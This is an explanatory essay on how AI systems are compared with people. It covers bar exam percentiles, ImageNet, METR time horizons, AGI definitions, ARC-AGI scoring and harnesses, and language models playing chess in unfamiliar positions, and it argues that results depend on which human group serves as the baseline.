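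But the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or newly licensed, and a careful driver with thirty years' experience may be much safer. Serious crashes are so rare that it is very hard to find out how safe the best drivers are. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before we could be 95% confident that it was safer. No person drives nearly that far in a lifetime, so we couldn't identify the best human driver from fatal crashes even in principle.

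The comparison with human drivers also depends on where self-driving cars operate. A company can choose cities with good weather and detailed maps, while people also drive on mountain roads in the snow. A car could therefore be safer than nearly every human driver in one city and unable to drive in another.

### The village idiot and Einstein in 2025

In 2025 an X user wrote that Yudkowsky's chart, which showed a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. But he added that AI had crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of its 75-year history, and had arguably only reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1. He had also won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject, apparently about a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad.

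This confused some readers, who thought the 2008 essay was about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's. Nothing that happened between 2020 and 2025 shows that this limit is close to Einstein's level. Yudkowsky replied that he meant he had been wrong about how long machines would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

Five years is about sixty times the month in the passage Bostrom quotes, but only a tenth of the 49 years machines took in chess. So Yudkowsky was badly wrong about a month, as was anyone who expected language models to need half a century. Five years may be an underestimate, since few people would say that the models of 2025 had reached Einstein's level.

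People who discussed his statement disagreed about why the crossing hadn't been faster. Some took the pace as evidence that the human range is wide, and that the similarity of human brains was never a good reason to expect a quick crossing. The game histories fit this explanation, but they would also fit a narrow range and slow research.

Others blamed the slowdown on the way developers train language models. A model that learns to predict human text can quickly reach roughly ordinary human level, because the internet is full of ordinary human writing. There is much less text by people like Einstein to imitate, so further progress needs new methods. On this view, the slowdown doesn't measure how much people differ in intelligence. One participant objected that there had been no slowdown, since the length of tasks models could complete had kept growing at least as fast as before.

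The Codeforces results support part of each argument. OpenAI credits most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems rather than for imitating text. So developers needed another method to get far beyond the 11th percentile, but once they had one, progress was very fast. Computers can automatically check whether a program passes its tests, which helped. Nobody can check a new theory of physics that way, so imitation might hold models back for longer in physics.

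A further reply was that language models aren't yet the kind of mind the original claim was about. If they solve problems very differently from people, their progress may be weak evidence of how fast a more humanlike AI would get from village idiot to Einstein. This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. Unless people agree in advance which systems count, they could dismiss every slow crossing by saying it involved the wrong kind of AI.

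Still others thought that crossing the range in a few years was fast enough to prove the chart right. On a graph of the whole history of life, or even of computing, a rise over five years looks nearly vertical. But in an older debate Yudkowsky had defined a fast rise in AI capability as one lasting "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The difference between a month and five years matters greatly to anyone preparing for such a rise, because five years is long enough for governments to pass laws and for researchers to study weaker systems.

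### What the crossing time says about people

Machines crossed the human range at programming in about a tenth of the time they took at chess, but this doesn't show that the range is ten times narrower. Comparing the ranges this way would require machines that improve equally fast at both tasks. Researchers could come closer to this by training one model with one method and testing it regularly on chess and programming. If crossing the human range took ten times as much computing at chess as at programming, that would be decent evidence that the chess range is wider for that method, though a method better suited to chess could reverse the result.

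Crossing times also depend on human training. A chess program has to match what a champion has learned from books, coaches and thousands of games, as well as any inborn talent. Suppose everyone had the same five years of lessons and ended up between 1200 and 2000, like the two adults imagined earlier. A program that gained 43 points a year would cross this range in about 19 years instead of 49, even though nobody's ability to learn chess would have changed.

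## Which people should a machine be compared with?

Every crossing time depends on who we count as a beginner and who we count as a champion. Claims about AI capabilities usually involve a similar choice, though developers don't always mention it. If a developer announces that its model scored at the 90th percentile on an exam, we can't interpret that number without knowing who else took the exam. A chess program that beats 90% of people who learned the rules last week may lose to everybody in a chess club.

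### One bar exam score, four percentiles

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* stated that the language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many American states take to become lawyers. It scored 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the case is still useful because the same score can be compared with different groups of people.

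Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source in OpenAI's documents for the percentile it reported. The exam's writers don't publish percentiles, so people rely on unofficial charts, mostly from Illinois. The Illinois chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, and OpenAI's figure probably comes from a similar chart. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam.

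Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple-choice half | Essay half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45 in the last row follows from the 62 above it. GPT-4 outscored about 62% of first-time candidates, but on Martínez's estimates about 31% of them scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those who failed gives:

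percentile among those who passed = (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is his figure for a score of 300. GPT-4's percentile depends on the pass mark as well as on its score. If the states raised the pass mark to 280, about 41% of first-time candidates would fail, and GPT-4's score of 298 would drop to the 36th percentile.

The essay percentiles are less reliable. The researchers who ran the simulated exam graded GPT-4's essays themselves, apparently without the official rubric or examiners' training. Even if their grades were right, the 15th percentile is too low, because Martínez treats everybody with fewer than 135 points on the essays as having failed the exam. Some of these people passed by doing well on the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 wrote better essays than they did.

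VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a course for lawyers that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. This seems right, although someone who has just passed the exam isn't an experienced lawyer either. The exam also tests general legal knowledge from memory, while lawyers can look things up. Martínez points out that GPT-4's training text in effect turned the closed-book exam into an open-book one.

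The machine's preparation also affects its ranking. GPT-4 got 71% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez gave it only the questions, and 80% with detailed instructions and several worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles for this half of the exam. That gap is larger than the gap between GPT-4's percentile among July candidates and its percentile among people who passed.

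### Trained and untrained eyes

The bar exam has a natural comparison group, because thousands of people take it every year. For many other AI tests, researchers have to find people and decide how much to teach them beforehand. Those choices can matter a lot, as they do for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In its best-known test, a program or person sees a picture and gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the picture belongs to.

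AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people without special training tried the test with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. For a trained standard, AI Impacts used two annotators from an earlier study who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred pictures. The better of them had an error rate of 5.1%, a little over a quarter of the untrained median.

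In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, so it beat the typical untrained person but not the best of the five. In 2015 another network reached 4.5% and passed the trained annotator. For those three years, whether machines were better than people at this task depended on which people they were compared with.

Even the 2015 date is less certain than it looks. The annotator labelled 1,500 pictures and got about 77 wrong, so the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 4% to 6.2%, which includes the network's 4.5%. AI Impacts also notes that nobody sorts ImageNet pictures as a hobby, so we don't know how well a talented person could do after years of practice. For a company that wants to know whether a machine could replace its picture sorters, the trained annotator is the better standard, because the company would train its staff too.

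### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, uses people in a different way. It times how long they take to complete a task and then checks whether a model can complete it at all. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted this formula to each model's results:

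chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*.

The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR used outside contractors for the longer tasks and its own staff for those that take a few seconds. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For most tasks, METR calculated human times from only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. If half the contractors finish a task in four hours and the other half give up after eight, METR rates it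 as a four-hour task.

Many contractors may have failed because of how METR paid them. They got bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others, so on a hard task they could often expect to earn more by giving up early and starting another. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models, it was about an hour and a half, even though METR would pay for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes, had already passed experienced professionals in 2025. Kwa and colleagues call the human figure artificially low because of the pay incentives.

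In one direct comparison of models with these contractors, the result depended heavily on how well the people performed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's contractors. By this definition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* warns against taking this figure literally. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes.

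Such a huge change is possible because the two success curves fall at almost the same rate. Suppose a model leads people by 1 in log odds on one-minute tasks. If its lead shrinks by 0.1 each time tasks get ten times longer, people catch up at ten billion minutes. If it shrinks by 0.5, they catch up at 100 minutes. A modest change in how hard people try can therefore determine whether the model seems far above human level or well below it.

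### Newcomers and maintainers

METR's contractors were skilled but new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one a new employee or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might be much faster.

Kwa and colleagues tested this on real problems from one of METR's own software projects. They compared contractors with the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Only four problems had times for both:

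| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's time divided by maintainer's | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The solution from the contractor who took 113 minutes still needed changes, so the real gap on that problem is larger. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models never fully solved it in about 30 attempts.

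If maintainers were 16 times as fast as contractors on every task, every model's horizon would be 16 times shorter when measured against maintainers. The models' results would stay the same, so dividing all the human times in the formula by 16 means dividing *h* by 16 too. A two-hour horizon measured against contractors would become seven and a half minutes.

But the ratios vary a great deal, while the extra time, shown in the last column of the table, is always between 64 and 93 minutes and averages 80. Perhaps contractors needed a little over an hour to get to know the project and then worked at a fairly normal speed. In that case we should subtract 80 minutes instead of dividing by 16, and the two-hour horizon becomes 40 minutes. For a task that takes a maintainer a whole day, the 80 minutes would hardly matter.

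Four problems from one project can't settle which is right, but Kwa and colleagues' check of another test, SWE-bench Verified, also suggests a fixed amount of extra time. The test's time estimates are for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours, as predicted.

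The choice of people can change how fast AI seems to improve, as well as how capable it seems at a given time. Horizons doubled about every 70 days with the SWE-bench estimates, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates may explain part of the difference. Easy tasks look very short when they are measured by how long they take people who already know the code, and this lowers the horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 6 minutes on METR's tasks but less than 1 minute on SWE-bench. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench.

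Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with short tasks. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, human time barely predicted how hard a task was for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fixed overhead may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

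Hardly anybody has done long tasks under test conditions. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the other 26. The same update gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That interval comes from resampling the tasks and the model's attempts, so it doesn't account for an error that made all the estimated times too long or all of them too short. In a separate list of limitations, METR (2026) says that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, and that different conventions for measuring human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

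Comparing models with newcomers, as METR does, is a reasonable way to judge whether a company could give a self-contained job to a model instead of a freelancer, but it's a poor guide to whether a model could replace someone who has worked on the same project for five years.

### Whose level is "human level"?

Defining human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), also involves choosing which people to compare it with. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so the paper would compare a system's English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in the language.

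This works well for tracking progress in one skill at a time, because a system gets no credit for beating people who never learned the skill. But the standard changes from skill to skill. Almost every adult in Hungary is skilled at Hungarian, while adults who are skilled at chess have chosen to study it, so reaching the 50th percentile takes much rarer ability or training in chess than in Hungarian.

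*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning, memory and speed. This comparison is useful for finding abilities that a model lacks. An educated adult can remember what happened last week and learn from it, so a model that can't do this falls short, however well it does in mathematics contests. The comparison is much less useful to an employer who needs a specialist. A hospital, for example, would need to compare a model with trained surgeons.

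The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, used a far more demanding definition in 2026. A system has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This suits forecasts about when machines could take over most office work. However, no human comes close to meeting it, since nobody is an excellent lawyer, translator, accountant and physicist at once. The definition would also delay AGI if machines lagged behind in a single occupation, even if they had already transformed all the others.

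These differences matter more when machines cross the human range slowly. In chess, the 90th percentile is about 256 rating points above the median if ratings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200. Programs historically gained an average of 43 points a year, so they needed about six years to cover that gap. In programming contests, OpenAI's models went from the 62nd percentile to the 89th in about three months, between o1-preview and o1. If other mental work turns out like chess, two forecasters could disagree by years simply because one is thinking of an average professional and the other of an excellent one.

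### How good are the human baselines?

A *human baseline* is the result people get on an AI test. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 baselines against a checklist drawn from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They found that researchers generally had not tested people rigorously enough, or described their methods well enough for others to judge them. Wei and colleagues conclude that the usual methods can't reliably support claims of "super-human" performance.

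Developers' own reports have similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models against the whole standard, not just the parts on human baselines. The reports included many of the requested details inconsistently, and none included all of them.

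Several benchmarks from 2026 describe their human participants more fully, and they show how different a "human baseline" can be:

| Benchmark | People | AI help | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ABC-Bench* (2026), on biology | Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience | None | Up to 5 hours per task |
| *AwarenessBench* (2026), on mental abilities of language models | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers | None | About 5 hours in total, at most |
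| *TasteVal* (2026), on designing experiments | 24 researchers with related experience, at least two per task | For writing code, but not for designing experiments or interpreting results | Same as for the AI systems |
| *AppSci-Bench* (2026), on building AI agents | Two people per task | Yes, an AI coding assistant | About 4 hours per task |

*ABC-Bench* checked participants' résumés and used screenshots to make sure nobody used AI. It paid $200 per finished task, which is $40 an hour for a biologist who takes all five hours and $100 an hour for one who finishes in two, so participants had some reason to hurry, much like METR's contractors. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 for up to five hours, or $14 an hour for somebody who used the full time. Readers can choose whichever of its three groups fits their question, but each group is small. With 12 people, the 95% interval for a group's average extends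 more than 0.6 standard deviations in each direction.

*TasteVal* sets a much higher standard. Its experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field before they started, and the baseline for each task is the best human attempt. If two equally good experts try a task and their scores are normally distributed, the better score will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above their mean. A model has to match the better score on every task, which neither expert does consistently. This standard is sensible for testing whether a model can replace a small team that keeps its best result, but too high for testing whether it can replace one researcher.

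In *AppSci-Bench*, people could use the same Claude model that powered the AI agent in the comparison. The agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks. This is evidence that a person can still add something to the model, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a person working alone. The agent's average also includes only its successful attempts, so it overstates the agent's performance if the agent often fails.

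*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, has no human baseline, on the grounds that the result would depend on people's experience, the time they had and whether someone reviewed their work. This is true, but the benchmark also estimates how long a human would need for each task, and that depends on experience too. It seems better to choose a group and describe it, or to test several groups, than to leave readers to imagine one.

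Anyone comparing a machine with people should report who the people were, how many took part, what training they had, how they were paid or otherwise motivated, which tools they could use and how much time they had. They should report the same details for the machine where they apply, along with how many attempts it had. For the bar exam, they might report that GPT-4 scored 298 points, more than an estimated 62% of first-time candidates, nearly all of them law graduates who had studied for the exam. The candidates weren't paid, but their careers depended on passing, and they worked from memory for about twelve hours. GPT-4 was given instructions written for the exam, and lawyers without examiners' training graded its essays.

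## Can ability to learn be compared instead of skill?

Even a carefully described human baseline compares only what people and machines can do, not how much practice they needed. Some researchers would rather compare how efficiently each learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that developers can get a program to almost any level of skill at a known task by building knowledge into it or giving it more training data.

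His simplest example is a program that stores situations with good responses and treats each new situation like the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited data it could play any video game, but it could never handle situations very different from its data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 is a real example. After 45,000 years' worth of practice, it beat top players, though only in a version with 16 characters instead of over 100. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

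Chollet thinks we can infer more from a person's chess skill than from a machine's. He argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks, whereas a program's skill may come from its programmers' thinking. He is right about the program but less convincing about the person, since intelligence accounts for only about 6% of the differences in skill among chess players.

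### Skill for a given amount of experience

Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much skill a learner gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. For a single task, his formula comes to roughly this:

efficiency = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

- *Skill* is how well the learner performs on new examples of the task after training.
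- *Generalization difficulty* is how far those new examples go beyond the training examples. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly also handles the new ones, and 1 if that program is no help at all.
- *Priors* are the share of a solution that the learner already has before training.
- *Experience* is the useful new information that the learner receives during training. Repeating a lesson adds nothing once the learner has absorbed it.

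The full formula gives each task a value and averages over many tasks. A learner that has practised every question on an exam gets no credit for passing, because the generalization difficulty is 0.

Suppose two people learn chess and reach the same rating, counted as a skill of 1. The generalization difficulty is 0.5 and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 units of experience, while the second needs 1.9 because they have to repeat many lessons. Their efficiencies are 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.5/(0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25, so the first is four times as efficient even though they play equally well.

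Unlike a ratio of IQs, this ratio is meaningful, because experience has a true zero. But it depends on the level of skill we choose. The two imagined players gained 300 and 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in practice. If we use hours as a proxy for experience, the less able player needs about 4.6 times as many hours as the other to reach 1200, but about 22 times as many to reach 1600. Chollet says we should always compare learners at a fixed level of skill, but the same two people look much further apart if that level is high.

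One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only learning efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems reasonable, since a physicist of 70 may learn a new board game more slowly than a student and still solve problems that the student can't. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

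### What did the learner already know?

If the first chess player's father had already taught her half of what she needed, her priors would be 0.6 instead of 0.1. With nothing else changed, her efficiency would fall from 1 to 0.5. So we can't use the formula without knowing what the learner knew at the start.

Chollet defines prior knowledge as how much the shortest computer program that solves a task would shrink if it could use everything already in the learner. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, and nobody can write out a human brain as a program. Chollet calls it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. A fair test should then need only what people seem to be born with, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. It should avoid words and even arrows, because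 people have to learn what they mean.

But in a test without words, adults can still use what they have learned from decades of handling objects and playing games, and a language model can still use what it has picked up from reading about puzzles. It is also unclear what counts as knowledge. Chollet would treat the expectation that objects don't vanish as a prior, but would treat assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence. He admits that this boundary is partly subjective.

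### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test along these lines, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. He described the test as fully solvable by humans because each task had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs, though it may be that none of them solved every task.

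*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, gives their history. In 2020 the program that won a public competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of possible rules. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%, and by 2026 the leading models could solve nearly all of the tasks. In March 2025 the foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2, after testing it on more than 400 untrained people. The participants took about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds on the first version. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%.

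The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid and has a handful of actions, but has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers used program length to check that the games were different enough. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

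The foundation measures how many actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its researchers hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the scoring rule, which for a system that needs more actions than people do is:

score on a level = (human actions / system's actions)²

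A system that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, about what a model would get by solving every level with 14 times as many actions as people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models usually need about as many actions as people once they have worked out how a game works, so the low scores in March mostly came from models that never worked it out.

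The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who failed, as METR's human times do. If ten people try a level and four complete it, in 50, 60, 80 and 100 actions, the baseline is 70. A model that takes 75 actions then falls short of the baseline despite doing better than eight of the ten people.

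The way testers were paid probably makes people look less efficient than they could be. Testers received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. This gave them a reason to finish quickly but not to use fewer actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, because reasoning doesn't count as an action. If the testers had lost a few cents for every action, they would probably have stopped to think more often.

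### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize calls such a setup a *harness*, meaning the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are some of Astra's scores, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do:

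| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

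The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer to me.

People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and would play badly if they forgot it. With this harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines learned to finish the games. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

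### Does practice on similar puzzles bring the problem back?

The action count covers only the experience a player gains during the game, but the formula gives equal weight to what the player knew beforehand. Suppose a person starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and needs 100 units of experience to master a game, while a model needs 48. If the model also started with 10 units, it is about 1.9 times as efficient as the person (110/58). If it started with 1,000 units because it had practised on thousands of similar games, the person is 9.5 times as efficient as the model (1,048/110), even though the action counts are the same as before.

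The foundation believes that training on similar tasks raised scores on the first two ARC tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can ask a model to invent new tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. After millions of such tasks, little in the real test is new to the model. As evidence, the paper cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

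This shows that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material. It doesn't show that anyone trained the model on millions of invented tasks, or how much the exposure raised its score. The material could have come from ARC's public tasks, which have been on the internet since 2019, and the paper says the exposure may have been accidental.

ARC Prize tried to avoid the problem in ARC-AGI-3 by making new games and keeping some of them private. That rules out memorizing the answers, but a model could still have practised on other small grid games, and ARC Prize doesn't estimate how much such practice Astra had. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar games in few actions, but much weaker evidence that it learns more efficiently, in Chollet's sense, than people do.

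### Language models in strange chess positions

Another way to separate learning from memory is to make a familiar task gradually less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with 1,500 chess positions in three groups of 500:

1. Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
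2. Intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and were absent from the database.
3. Unfamiliar positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The researchers gave each position to the models as a line of text and asked for the best move. These are the percentages of illegal moves:

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
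| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The figures for the GPT models use a slightly different move notation from those for Gemini and Claude, but the pattern is the same in both.

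Pleiss and colleagues also measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Even when they counted only legal moves, the GPT models without much reasoning did no better than random play in unfamiliar positions. In familiar ones, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random moves.

Chess masters also lose most of their advantage in memory when the pieces are placed randomly, so people would probably choose worse moves in such positions too. The study has no human results, but it does include Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 hundredths of a pawn across the three groups, a ratio of about 14. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss was about 16 times as high in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones. A large ratio can therefore occur even in a program that plays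 very well in all three groups.

The illegal moves are better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has to deal with it immediately. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without one. So it mostly followed the rules in unfamiliar positions but often missed a check. The weaker models had trouble more generally. Even without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones.

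Some of Claude's failures also occurred because its answers reached a length limit that the researchers had set. This happened in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress is slowing in unfamiliar positions, where the average loss fell by only about 14% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. But letting GPT-5 reason more cut that loss by a further 65%, and the slowdown appears only if one ignores this gain. The researchers tested the newer Gemini and Claude models only at their lowest settings, so the study doesn't show how well they play when they reason at length. The study is good evidence that models answering quickly rely heavily on familiar patterns, but weaker evidence that language models in general can't go beyond them.

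### Knowledge in place of intelligence

In online discussions, some people argue that language models make up for limited intelligence with enormous knowledge. Others reply that developers haven't tried to make models learn from less data, because adding data has been the easier way to improve them.

The difference in data is large. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words by the age of 20. A model trained on ten trillion words has had nearly 70,000 times as many. But it also learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any person, so it isn't 70,000 times worse at learning. A person also learns by seeing and touching things, which a count of words leaves out.

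One might answer that evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years. Chollet thinks this gave people only limited knowledge, because natural selection adds information to genes very slowly and can only add what stays useful for a long time. If he is right, people do learn language from far less information than current models use.

The reply about research effort plausibly explains why models might be inefficient, but it doesn't show that they could be much more efficient. To find out, a leading developer would have to put serious effort into training a model on only as much text as a child encounters. Smaller research projects have tried this, but the large companies mostly compete on what their models can do.

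The comparison also depends on whether prior training counts as part of learning. Astra needed about half as many actions as people in new games, but it had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read. Similarly, a graduate may learn a new computer program in an hour because of twenty years of education, and might not seem a fast learner if those years were counted. An employer who wants a model to learn a new job should care more about how fast it learns after training, while someone asking how close its design is to a human brain's should care more about the total including training.

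### Is there a *g* for machines?

If machines had a general intelligence like people's, one might hope to place both on the same scale. Researchers have looked for a common factor in language models' test scores, much as Spearman did with human scores. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, and that larger models scored higher on the common factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described their set of models better than one.

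A common factor among models needn't have the same cause as *g* in people. Suppose a model's score on each test is its size plus a part specific to that test, where size and the specific parts are independent and each has a variance of 1. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.5 and a common factor will appear, but among models of the same size the correlation will be zero. Similarly, if children aged 5 to 15 all took the same tests, a common factor in their scores would largely measure age, because older children do better at almost everything.

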